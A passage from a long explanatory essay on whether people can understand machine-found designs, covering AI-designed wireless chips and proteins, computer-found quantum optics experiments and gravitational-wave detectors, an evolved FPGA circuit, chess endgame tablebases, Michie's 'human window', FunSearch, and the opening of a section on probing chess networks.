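The model's circuits were useful but rough. Zhou and Sengupta measured the error in its predictions on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). The error averaged 0.30 for the evolved layouts, compared with 0.76 for a fixed guess that ignored the layout. For random layouts it was only 0.15. This suggests that the evolved layouts may depend on finer effects that a simple circuit leaves out, though the test covered just eight evolved layouts and five random ones. The model also placed the five layouts meant for 40 GHz between 55 and 90 GHz, so an engineer who relied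 on it would not fully understand them.

The repairs are better evidence of understanding. The model could change at most 12 of a layout's 324 cells and had five simulations to test its attempts. In one layout, it identified a patch of metal as a plate connected only to the ground. It proposed cutting the plate loose and joining it to the signal path by changing two cells. The original layout failed to deliver about 17 per cent of the available power. The model predicted that the edit would reduce this to about 9 per cent, and the simulator gave 10 per cent.

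There are about 52,000 ways to change two cells on that grid, and some of the others would presumably help too. Zhou and Sengupta did not test whether random changes would have worked as well with the same number of simulations. But the model's first attempt improved all seven layouts, before it had seen the results of any of its own edits. That would be surprising if the model had learned nothing about what the metal does.

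The equivalent circuits use terms engineers already know, so a person can check them. Zhou and Sengupta also say that how such structures work has received little study, and the first attempts to explain them have already produced partial explanations. It is therefore too strong to say that people cannot follow these designs.

### Choosing a readable design

Much of the strangeness of these designs comes from letting a program fill each cell of the layout separately. Electronics For You reports that Sengupta's group has built a system that offers different styles of layout. One setting produces highly unconventional layouts for the best performance, while another stays closer to traditional ones, which engineers can analyse and debug more easily. The article does not give the difference in performance between the two, which would show how much the unconventional layouts help.

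A program that works with standard parts can produce a design that any specialist would recognise. *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to operate ordinary chip-design software. With some human help, the model designed a 240 to 251 GHz transmitter from blocks with known functions: an oscillator, amplifiers, a frequency doubler and a bow-tie-shaped antenna. In simulation, the transmitter produced about 3 to 4 milliwatts. An unconventional design might perform better, but this one shows that machine-designed chips needn't be hard to understand.

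### Proteins that stick to a target

One of the AI methods behind the Princeton chips is also important in biology. In Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, Mengdi Wang, who works on the project's machine learning, said its two main techniques would be reinforcement learning and diffusion models, and gave protein design as an example of what diffusion models can do.

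A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. There are 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Many drugs work by binding, or sticking, to a particular protein in the body. To make a new protein that does this, a designer chooses the target and searches for a sequence that should fold into a shape that fits it. Specialised programs often search in stages, with one network proposing the shape, another choosing a sequence for it, and a third predicting whether that sequence would fold and bind as intended.

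In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could do much of the work of designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. In laboratory tests, there was evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

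Even an 11 per cent success rate can be useful, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, a batch of 20 would contain at least one binder about nine times out of ten. In 2023, RFdiffusion, a specialised diffusion model, had a reported success rate of about 19 per cent, also across five targets. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because some targets are much harder than others and laboratories set different thresholds for calling something a binder.

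Biochemists know in general why proteins bind. The surfaces have to fit together, with positive charges near negative ones and water-repelling patches pressed against each other. If a design works, researchers can often determine the structure of the bound pair and see which parts touch. They can explain such a protein better than anyone can yet explain most of the wireless chips, because its parts have recognisable jobs.

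But predicting how a design will behave is much harder for proteins than for chips. A simulator can usually calculate a metal structure's response accurately before anyone builds it. A protein's binding strength depends on a small difference between large quantities, because both surfaces lose contact with water and some freedom to move when they bind. At room temperature, a tenfold change in binding strength corresponds to an energy difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, which a single hydrogen bond can sometimes supply. A small error in the calculation can therefore make a useless design look like a good one.

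The failures are often harder to explain than the successes. A protein that doesn't bind may have folded into the wrong shape, clumped with copies of itself, or folded correctly but bound too weakly to detect. Separate experiments can distinguish these cases, but laboratories have little reason to run them on every failed design once they have one that works. To work as a drug, a protein that binds must also reach its target in the body and have the right effect there.

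## Were the strange designs ever explained afterwards?

Engineers have only begun to explain the Princeton chips. Physicists have had longer to study some equally odd designs, and in the best case they learned a principle that they now use themselves. In the worst case, a circuit from the 1990s, the central effect was still unexplained after years of analysis.

### Ten dimensions instead of nine

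Two photons (particles of light) are entangled when they share a single quantum state, so that measurements on them agree more closely than separate properties of each photon could explain. The physicist Mario Krenn compares the dimensions of entanglement to colours. In two dimensions, both photons might turn out red or both green, and a third dimension adds the possibility that both are blue.

In March 2014, as a doctoral student in Vienna, Krenn set a program to look for more complex entangled states. It assembled virtual experiments from a list of his laboratory's equipment, calculated the result of each one, and kept useful arrangements as new building blocks. He allowed it two crystals, each able to turn laser light into a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He assumed the limit was nine dimensions, since each pair had three possibilities and three times three is nine. He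 told Dharna and colleagues that when he came back a week later, the program had found a state entangled in ten dimensions.

His calculation assumed that each crystal would make one pair. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016), in *Entanglement by Path Identity*, explain that the program's experiment also used the cases where one crystal made both pairs and the other made none. The photons' paths overlapped, so nothing about the photons revealed which crystal had made them. In quantum mechanics, alternatives that cannot be distinguished combine into one state, called a superposition. Here, the superposition of the photons' possible origins helped to entangle them.

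After a few days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn found that the trick had a precedent. In 1991, Leonard Mandel's group had set up two crystals, either of which could make a pair. A pair from the first would take paths *a* and *b*, and a pair from the second would take *c* and *d*:

|*a*⟩|*b*⟩ + |*c*⟩|*d*⟩

The group then lined up *b* with *d*, so that one photon always left by the same path:

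(|*a*⟩ + |*c*⟩)|*d*⟩

The photon in *d* now carries no information about where it came from, and its partner is in a superposition of *a* and *c*. Krenn had not known about this experiment, and nobody had studied the idea as a way of creating entanglement.

Finding the precedent did not fully explain the new state, because the program's experiment contained a lot of other equipment. So the team gave the program easier problems. They first allowed it only crystals and devices that shift a photon from one mode to the next, and it still found high-dimensional states. They then limited it to two dimensions, using horizontal and vertical polarisation, and it found a solution simple enough for them to see the basic idea.

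One experiment in the paper needs just four crystals and four paths:

| Crystal | Paths its photons take | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* and *c* | Horizontal |
| 2 | *b* and *d* | Horizontal |
| 3 | *c* and *d* | Vertical |
| 4 | *a* and *b* | Vertical |

The experimenters keep only the runs in which one photon arrives in each path. That happens if crystals 1 and 2 both fire, or if 3 and 4 do. If 1 and 3 fire, two photons arrive in *c* and none in *b*, and every other combination fails in a similar way. In the runs they keep, the photons are therefore all horizontal or all vertical. Nothing shows which pair of crystals fired, so the four photons are entangled, although no crystal made an entangled pair.

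A physicist can use this rule without the program. Krenn and his co-authors extended it by hand to more photons and more dimensions, and noticed that a common source of entangled photons was already its simplest case. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reported a laboratory experiment based on the idea. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that the 2016 paper was unusual because none of its authors had invented its central idea and they had only analysed the computer's output.

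### From crystals to graphs

In the same work, the researchers counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found an unexpected link to graph theory, the mathematics of dots joined by lines. The numbers also count the ways of drawing up a round-robin tournament for two, four, six and eight teams, if the order of the rounds doesn't matter. Every team plays once in each round, just as every path must receive one photon in a successful run.

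In the graph of an experiment, each dot is a path and each line is a crystal, joining the two paths it feeds. A successful run is a set of lines that touches every dot exactly once, which mathematicians call a perfect matching. The four-crystal experiment becomes a square. Each pair of opposite sides is a perfect matching and gives one of the two parts of the entangled state.

It took several more months to work out what this connection was good for. Physicists can now translate a question about photons into one about graphs, answer it there, and translate the answer back.

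Graphs also helped with a problem that Krenn's first program, called MELVIN, had left him with. It had solved another task overnight, producing a complex state of three entangled photons that he had failed to reach by weeks of educated guessing. In Scientific American's *Physicists Unleash AI to Devise Unthinkable Experiments*, he said that he could calculate the solution perfectly but still found it very difficult to understand intuitively. (Nicolas Gisin, a physicist in Geneva, was asked whether the program's results were really so counterintuitive or useful, and replied that he was not impressed.)

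In *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2022) say earlier designs were hard to understand because of the programs that produced them. Those programs could find unknown solutions, but nothing in them favored presenting the solutions simply. Their program, PyTheus, works directly on graphs and reduces them to a simpler form. They report that in several cases the reason a solution worked was then hard to miss.

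### The design that Krenn thought was wrong

One PyTheus design baffled the researchers at first. Its task was entanglement swapping, which Zeilinger and others had proposed in 1993. The usual method starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement on B and C, called a Bell-state measurement, then entangles A and D, which have never interacted.

Krenn's student Sören Arlt asked the program for the best way to do this and got a design that looked nothing like the 1993 scheme. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The group confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that the design should work.

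In December 2024, a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (Wang, Hou et al., 2024) that they had built it. Their setup has four photon-pair sources feeding four paths. Source 1 feeds paths 1 and 3, source 2 feeds 2 and 4, source 3 feeds 1 and 2, and source 4 feeds 3 and 4. All four paths receive one photon each only if sources 1 and 2 fire together or sources 3 and 4 do.

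The photons in paths 2 and 3 are vertically polarised in both cases, so detecting them doesn't reveal which sources fired. The photons in paths 1 and 4 are both vertical in one case and both horizontal in the other, which leaves them entangled. The experiment doesn't need entangled pairs to start with or a Bell-state measurement.

Drawn as a graph, this design is the same square as the four-crystal experiment of 2016, with different polarisations, so the explanation of Krenn's first surprise also explains this one. He had co-written the rule years earlier and still did not believe the design when he saw it, so evidently someone can know a principle and not recognise it in an unfamiliar setting.

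The measured state matched the ideal one with a fidelity of 86.8 per cent. In a standard test of quantum correlations it scored 2.27, with an uncertainty of 0.08, above the maximum of 2 that any explanation based on ordinary local properties allows. The group then turned down the two sources that feed path 2 and stopped detecting the photon in path 3, whereas ordinary swapping has to detect both helper photons. Fidelity fell to 61.4 per cent, still clearly above the 50 per cent needed to prove entanglement.

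The method might therefore save equipment in quantum networks. In the main experiment, however, the photons are entangled only in the runs where one is detected in each path, and the experimenters must pick out those runs afterwards.

### A detector for ripples in space

Krenn's next project, on gravitational-wave detectors, was much larger. Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. The two LIGO detectors in the United States detect them by splitting a laser beam between two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the arms' relative length by less than the width of a proton.

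Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist who led the team optimising LIGO in the mid-2000s, wanted to know whether a computer could find a better layout. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) estimates that ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, not counting different distances or reflectivities.

The team treated this as an inverse design problem and built a template from a grid of cells, each holding a beam splitter surrounded by mirrors. Setting a mirror to let nearly all the light through effectively removes it, so the program can change the layout by adjusting numbers. The largest template had 463 of these numbers. The search program, Urania, ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel and used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on one processor core.

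The team compared the results with LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector. They first re-optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each scientific target, so a design that still beat it had to have a better layout. At its best frequency, the top all-purpose design was 4.2 times as sensitive as Voyager, and the top design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was 5.3 times as sensitive.

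### Making the detectors readable

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that people could not understand the early designs at all. He said they were too complicated and had no sense of symmetry or beauty, and that he would have called one ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

The team had to simplify a design before they could study it. They pushed each mirror or beam splitter to its most or least transparent setting and kept the change if sensitivity barely dropped. This usually got rid of most of the lasers. They removed stretches of the light's path that made no difference, and replaced some groups of mirrors with a single mirror that did the same job. Then they optimised what was left. Adhikari said that even then it took months to understand what the design was doing.

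Most of the designs the team examined share an unusual arrangement of lasers. LIGO sends one laser through a beam splitter into both arms, whereas these designs shine a separate laser into each arm. The arrangement resembles an old proposal by Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders. With it, the all-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers in place of Voyager's single 152-watt one. But the arrangement responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does, so it can't explain the improvement on its own.

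The more important addition in the all-purpose design is a three-kilometre filter cavity, which Quanta calls a ring, between the main interferometer and the detector. The brightness of a laser beam fluctuates slightly, and brighter light pushes the mirrors harder. This movement shifts the phase of the light (the timing of its waves), so fluctuations in brightness and phase are linked. A detector that measures the right mixture of the two can cancel much of the noise. That mixture depends on the frequency of the gravitational wave, and the long cavity adjusts it for each frequency.

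Krenn and his co-authors compare this to variational readout, a scheme published in 2001 that grew out of work by Sergey Vyatchanin and colleagues in Moscow in the 1990s. That fits Adhikari's remark to Quanta that the design was probably using principles that Russian physicists had identified decades ago but nobody had tried in an experiment. In the team's simulations, fluctuations in brightness hardly reached the detector at any frequency, as the theory predicts. The design also benefits from letting a little light leak from the cavity back into the interferometer. Sealing the leak made the simulated detector 1.4 times less sensitive at 30 Hz.

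Adhikari's group, Caltech Experimental Gravity, gives a different explanation on its website. *Generative Optical Design* attributes the gain to a form of internal signal recycling that widens the range of frequencies the detector can pick up. The paper's account is safer to rely on because it reports specific checks, but the disagreement suggests that even this design hasn't been fully explained.

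The explanation of the supernova design comes from a clean test. The design has a 17-metre cavity between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, so the laser can move them. When the team gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulation, so that light could not move them, the signal lost a roughly thousandfold amplification. The light had been acting like a spring, an effect that physicists already knew from LIGO's standard layout but had never used in this form.

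The design for neutron-star mergers was the least intuitive of the three that the paper explains. To get a version they could explain, the researchers simplified the design, which halved its sensitivity. They still cannot explain everything that made the program's original design better.

### The designs nobody has explained

Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known these ideas. A detector's range grows with its sensitivity, and the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of its range, so that gain would let LIGO cover about 33 to 52 per cent more space. The much larger figures in the paper are for new designs aimed at particular targets, at the frequencies where those designs perform best.

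All these gains exist only in simulation, and according to Caltech Experimental Gravity, nobody has built any of the designs. The first simplified versions had short cavities and would have had too much noise from heat in the mirror coatings, so the team had to optimise them again with longer cavities. The all-purpose design still needs better coatings to give its full benefit at low frequencies. By contrast, the Nanjing group has tested the PyTheus design with real photons.

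The team has published all its winning designs in an online "zoo", but most have no detailed explanation. The paper gives the total as 50 in some places and 59 in others. Its breakdown by target adds up to 59:

| Target | Designs | Explained in detail in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| All-purpose | 7 | 1 |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10 | 0 |
| Supernovae | 3 | 1 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 39 | 1 |

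Some of the other 56 designs probably use the same tricks, since the unusual laser arrangement turned up in most of those the team looked at. But in 2025, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reported that many of the program's techniques were still "completely alien" to the researchers.

The backlog of unexplained designs is likely to grow. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) replaced much of the slow simulation with a surrogate model and found better designs in hours than the ordinary optimiser found in five days. People still take months to explain a single design. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that physicists will need new tools to interpret such designs.

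### Thompson's chip

The hardest design to explain was also one of the smallest, a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced by evolutionary search in the mid-1990s. He tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the work.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, set by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

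A person designing such a circuit would normally include a clock to measure the length of each wave, but Thompson provided none. The cells switch within billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to measure a time far longer than its cells take to switch. After a few thousand generations, which took two to three weeks, it worked almost perfectly.

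Thompson then held cells at a fixed value to find out which ones mattered, and fewer than 40 of the 100 did. A few of those had no connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. He suggested they might act through the chip's power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, and it worked less well in another part of the same chip until he evolved it for about 100 more generations.

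Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell returned to the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They probed its signals, changed its operating conditions and measured its power use. The input switches between high and low, and they found that the circuit settled on its answer within about 200 billionths of a second after each high pulse ended. The answer depended on how long the pulse lasted, but every measurement indicated that the circuit was inactive during the pulse.

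They could explain how feedback loops turned some tiny difference into a clean output. They could not explain the difference itself. They ruled out hidden switching activity and the chip warming itself up, among other possibilities, and concluded that the timing depended on some subtle physical property of the chip. No later work seems to have identified it. (Layzell later worked on another evolved circuit, which turned out to be acting as a radio.)

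### What made an explanation possible

Size alone can't explain why some of the designs were better understood than others. Thompson's circuit used fewer than 40 cells, and a detector template had hundreds of adjustable numbers, yet physicists got further in explaining the detectors.

Simulation mattered more, because a simulated design can use only the effects that someone put into the simulator, so whatever makes it work must follow from equations people already have. Researchers can also switch those effects off one at a time, as Krenn's team did by giving the mirrors infinite mass. Thompson had no complete list of what his chip could do, and he could not switch off one physical effect without affecting the rest.

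Older theory also helped people explain the designs. Mandel's experiment was more than 20 years old when Krenn's program rediscovered its trick, and variational readout and optical springs were already in the literature. Even so, Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist at the University of Toronto, told Quanta that thousands of people had thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years. They had missed these combinations even though much of the theory was available. The explained designs are also a biased sample, because people most easily explain a design that resembles something they know. If any of the detectors depends on a truly new idea, it is probably among the 56.

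The explanations also differ in how far people can reuse them. The one for Krenn's ten-dimensional state became a general method that also covers the PyTheus design. The ideas behind the detectors may prove as useful, but so far they have led only to more simulations. Even a complete account of Thompson's circuit might not have helped another engineer much, because the circuit did not work properly when Thompson moved it to a different corner of the chip. He later tested candidates on several chips at different temperatures, which made it much harder for a circuit to succeed by relying on one chip's peculiarities.

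## Does every good solution have a reason that a person could grasp?

Physicists have explained only three of their 59 detector designs in detail, and nobody knows whether the rest have explanations. Chess endings with only a few pieces are a cleaner case, because computers have worked out perfect play in them without a neural network, and they involve no hidden physics of the kind found in Adrian Thompson's circuit. Yet strong players often can't say why a perfect move is right.

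### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase gives the perfect result and the best moves for every position with a given set of pieces. To build one, a computer lists every arrangement of the pieces twice, once for each side to move. To find White's wins, it first marks the positions where Black is already in checkmate. Then it marks every position from which White can move to one of those. Next, it marks the positions where every legal move by Black leads to a marked one. It repeats these two steps until there is nothing more to mark, then does the same for Black's wins. The remaining positions are draws. Because captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, the computer has to finish the smaller tables first.

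Suppose White has a queen on h7 and moves the king to c6, facing a lone black king on c8. Black can only move to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7 respectively. The computer works this out backward, from the two mates to White's king move.

| Pieces, including both kings | Positions | Longest forced mate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 28 moves |
| 4 | 125 million | 43 moves |
| 5 | 26 billion | 127 moves |
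| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 262 moves |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 549 moves |

These are the lengths when the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. They are calculated without the rule that lets either player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Chess's governing body allowed extra moves for some endings when computers found longer wins, but withdrew all the exceptions in 1992. Many of the longest wins would therefore be draws in a real game. The eight-piece tables are still incomplete.

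The tables also revealed an error in human theory. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that a knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into. This gave players a reason they could understand and use for calling the ending a draw, but the tablebase shows that the bishops generally win, although they may need 66 moves to capture the knight and 78 to give mate.

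### "It's in the table"

In 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories (not the Thompson of the evolved circuit) brought a table of about four million queen-against-rook positions to a conference in Toronto. The side with the queen almost always wins with correct play, and masters could normally beat any human defender. But two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried repeatedly to beat the table and failed, even though every position they faced was a win.

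Players learn never to separate the rook from its king in this ending, because the king protects it, but the table's defence repeatedly separated them. *The Creative Computer* (1984), by the British AI researcher Donald Michie and Rory Johnston, describes how Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but the only answer to any such question was that the move was in the table.

The grandmaster Walter Browne also played against Thompson's table. He failed to win the first game within 50 moves, but after studying for a couple of weeks he won a second on the last move allowed. So the ending was hard, but a person could learn enough of it to win.

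Six-piece endings seem much harder for people to understand. The longest win among them, with a rook and knight against two knights, takes 262 moves. After playing through them all, the chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess the day before. "It's like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian," he wrote. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, Frederic Friedel recalls proposing an experiment with such endings at Garry Kasparov's training camp. Kasparov answered, "we know that humans cannot solve these kinds of endings." He was stating what he expected, since the experiment had not yet begun.

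The grandmaster John Nunn, who wrote three books analysing more than twenty endings from Thompson's tables, was more hopeful. *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* (Haworth and Velliste, 1998) reports that he finished the work confident that people would go on explaining endings "in more human friendly terms". But Nunn was writing about endings with at most five pieces, so he and Krabbé may both be right.

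### The human window

Michie thought the trouble with Thompson's table was its form. A program can play an ending by looking up every answer, which takes a lot of memory and almost no calculation. It can also start from the rules and search every continuation, which takes little memory and a huge amount of calculation. People are bad at both. Michie argued that between these extremes lies a narrow band of methods, which he called the human window, that need no more memory or calculation than a person can manage.

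In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino say that a method is in the human window only if a person can both understand it and carry it out.

| Way of playing queen against rook | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the move for each position | No | Yes |
| Search every continuation to the end | Yes | No |
| Use rules that match types of position to moves | Yes | Yes |
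| Aim for a series of smaller goals, with a short search for each | Yes | Yes |

A player could easily look up a move in a printed queen-against-rook table, but the table would fill 10,000 pages at 400 positions a page, and a player who memorised it would still not know what any move was for. A smaller goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, gives the player a reason for a move and reduces the number of continuations to consider.

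Michie and the chess master Danny Kopec wrote a 1983 report for the European Community on this mismatch between machine representations and human concepts. *The Creative Computer* sets out Michie's argument that programmers normally choose whichever representation runs best on a machine. Machines have far more memory and speed than people, so the two will usually need different representations. When the machine then does something odd, its supervisors can't tell whether it has failed or has found a good industrial solution that looks as strange as separating the king from the rook does in chess.

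Michie wanted engineers to build programs around human concepts from the start and accept some loss of performance. As with Deep Blue, printing out the calculation would not help, and adding an easier-to-use screen at the end would not be enough.

His best example was a steel mill in the Netherlands that Hoogovens automated in the 1970s. The operators could override the computer but did not understand how it controlled the rollers. According to Van Emden and Vellino, they were tempted to intervene when the computer was working better than they could. After they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they needed to. The mill's output fell below that of plants using older methods.

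*The Creative Computer* also cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes. This example fits Michie's argument less well because the operators had too much information about an ordinary breakdown, whereas the steelworkers faced a control method they did not understand.

Michie and Johnston were clearly wrong to expect that the machines of the 1990s would become unusable without a change in design. People use a great deal of software without understanding how it works, and Michie and Johnston accept in their book that this does no harm in simpler tasks. Michie's concern is much stronger when a person has to decide in time whether to overrule the machine.

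Van Emden and Vellino argue that the cheapest computer that can do a job should use a method somewhere between storing every answer, which needs a huge memory, and searching every possibility, which needs a very fast processor. In the chess endgame of queen against rook, such methods use concepts that people recognise. But a method of this kind can still be unreadable. Leela's chess network is far smaller than a table of all chess positions and needs far less calculation than a complete search, yet a player cannot read its weights as advice.

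### How much does one rule cover?

A good rule replaces many separate answers. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. With ten piles of up to 1,000 matches each, a table of the best move in every position would have about 10³⁰ entries. But to play perfectly, a player only needs to write the pile sizes in binary and move so that every column contains an even number of 1s.

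Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The middle column has a single 1, so the winning move is to take two matches from the pile of 3. That leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of 1s in every column. Any move the opponent makes leaves at least one column odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. The method is short, and these steps also show why it works.

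Chess endings are less tidy. One of the simplest, king and pawn against king, has about 165,000 positions. If the black king is too far away to catch the pawn, White keeps pushing it until it becomes a queen. In Haworth and Velliste's counts, this rule accounts for 36,958 of White's 48,795 wins when it is Black's turn, or 76 per cent.

Explaining the other 11,837 wins takes more ideas. In one position, White has a king on d1 and a pawn on c3, and Black's king is on f8. Moving the white king to c2 wins, while moving it to d2 only draws. The table proves this by following every possible reply to its end. A chess teacher would say that moving to c2 helps White gain the opposition, where the kings face each other with one square between them and the side to move has to give way.

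The proof is complete but covers only this position. Players can use the opposition, a less complete argument, in many other positions, including ones they have never seen. Similarly, a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line without giving anyone an idea to use elsewhere.

Even in this small ending, a complete set of such rules is hard to write. Haworth and Velliste report that programmers kept adding rules but still failed to cover some positions, and that even a master rated 2342 missed a win. People can explain most of the ending simply, but the remaining cases make the explanation much longer.

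A table need not have a short rule. There are 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to mark 165,000 positions as wins or draws, but only 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters, at eight bits a character. So almost none of the possible tables has a rule that fits in 1,000 characters. Real chess tables are far from random, as the running pawn shows, so this doesn't prove that any of them lacks a short rule, but we can't assume that they all have one.

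A shorter description isn't always an explanation either. One version of the seven-piece tables takes up 18.4 terabytes, only about a third of a bit per position, but people can't read the compressed files as chess advice. The rules of chess and the method of working backwards from checkmate fit on a few pages and together determine every entry in the table, but using them takes an enormous amount of calculation. A useful explanation has to meet both limits in Michie's window by being short and quick to apply.

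### What the hardness proofs say

Ordinary chess has a fixed number of positions, so mathematicians study how the difficulty grows by using a generalised version with larger boards and more pieces. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, in the worst cases, the time needed to decide who wins grows exponentially with the size of the board. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under rules that forbid only the immediate recapture of a single stone.

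Therefore, no method for these games can be both right about every position and quick on large boards, so generalised chess has no quick rule like the one for Nim. This suggests that no short, quick rule covers every position in ordinary chess either, but it doesn't prove it, because the result is about boards of growing size and ordinary chess is played on a board of fixed size.

The proofs also suggest that some wins on large boards have no reason short enough for anyone to check quickly. If every winning position on every board had such a reason, generalised chess would belong to NP, the class of problems for which a correct "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. Every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time would then belong to NP too, which computer scientists widely believe is false. The wins without a short reason need not look like anything on an ordinary chessboard.

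None of this shows that a particular move lacks a short explanation. A mate in one is easy to explain on a board of any size. Even a strange move from a table can have a simple point that a player can understand without the table. In a chess study that Harold van der Heijden published in 2001, White can draw by moving the king to b4, but not by moving it to b5. The trainer Mark Dvoretsky was sure that the position came from Thompson's tables. Three moves later, the players may reach a position where having to move is a disadvantage, and Kb4 leaves Black to move there.

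### A program instead of a list

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind and several mathematicians published in December 2023, gave its answers in a form that people could study. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is closely related to the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, with three values for each. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large such a collection can be when there are more features.

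FunSearch looked for a small computer program that would build a large collection of cards, whereas an ordinary search would look for the collection itself. With eight features, there are 6,561 possible cards and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections.

The researchers wrote a fixed outline that adds cards one at a time, skipping any that would complete a set. A language model wrote the missing part, a function that decides which cards to try first. Another program ran each version and scored it by the size of the collection it built. FunSearch then gave the language model some of the best versions as examples to improve on, and favoured shorter programs among those with similar scores.

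With eight features, it found a collection of 512 cards, beating the previous record of 496. Written out as a list, the collection is 4,096 digits long, and it is hard to tell from the list how anyone could have found it. But the program was short enough for the researchers to study, and they used what they learned to write an explicit construction of the same collection by hand.

The researchers learned something more useful from a related problem. Mathematicians can build very large cap sets from smaller collections of strings that satisfy certain conditions. When the researchers read the program FunSearch had written for strings of 12 digits, they noticed a symmetry that nobody had asked for. The 12 places fell into four groups of three, and rotating the digits within any group left the whole collection unchanged.

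The researchers then searched only for collections with the same kind of symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so they could work with strings of up to 24 digits. The largest cap set grows roughly like *C* to the power of the number of features, and their results raised the known lower limit on *C*. Earlier work had shown that *C* was at least 2.2180. FunSearch's first collection raised this to 2.2184, and the searches that used the symmetry raised it to 2.2202. The gain was small, but most of it came after people had understood something in the program and used it to guide the search.

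They had to notice the symmetry themselves, and it doesn't fully explain why such large collections exist. But they could hardly have learned as much from a list of the strings as they did from the program.

A machine's answer is therefore hard to follow partly because of its form, and another form may help. The problem itself may also make the answer hard to follow. The 262-move win may be an example, because its moves are certainly perfect and nobody seems to have found a short reason for them. This doesn't prove that no short reason exists, since there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible explanations of 1,000 characters, too many for anyone to try.

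Requiring a readable answer can also rule out the best one. FunSearch can find only solutions that a fairly short program can build. If the largest cap set for some number of features has no pattern, FunSearch will miss it, though a direct search for the set could in principle find it.

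## What do researchers find inside a network that plays better than they do?

Mathematicians could learn from FunSearch's programs because the programs were short enough to read. Nobody can read a chess network's weights that way, and one much-studied version of Leela Chess Zero has about 109 million of them. Researchers instead study what the network calculates before it outputs a move.

A network works in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, change with the board position, while the weights stay fixed after training. The main part of AlphaZero's chess network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.

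### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a known concept from the activations. To test for king safety, researchers run the network on many thousands of positions and record the activations at one layer. An ordinary chess program scores king safety in each position, and the researchers fit a weighted sum that comes as close as possible to those scores:

score ≈ *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

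The *z*s are the activations, and researchers fit the *w*s and *b*. If the formula also works on new positions, that layer contains easily extracted information about king safety.

The probe's formula has to be simple because the board determines how safe the king is. A complicated enough probe could calculate king safety from any complete record of the position, so its success would reveal nothing about the network. Researchers also run the same probe on the raw board or on an untrained network to see how much the trained network adds.

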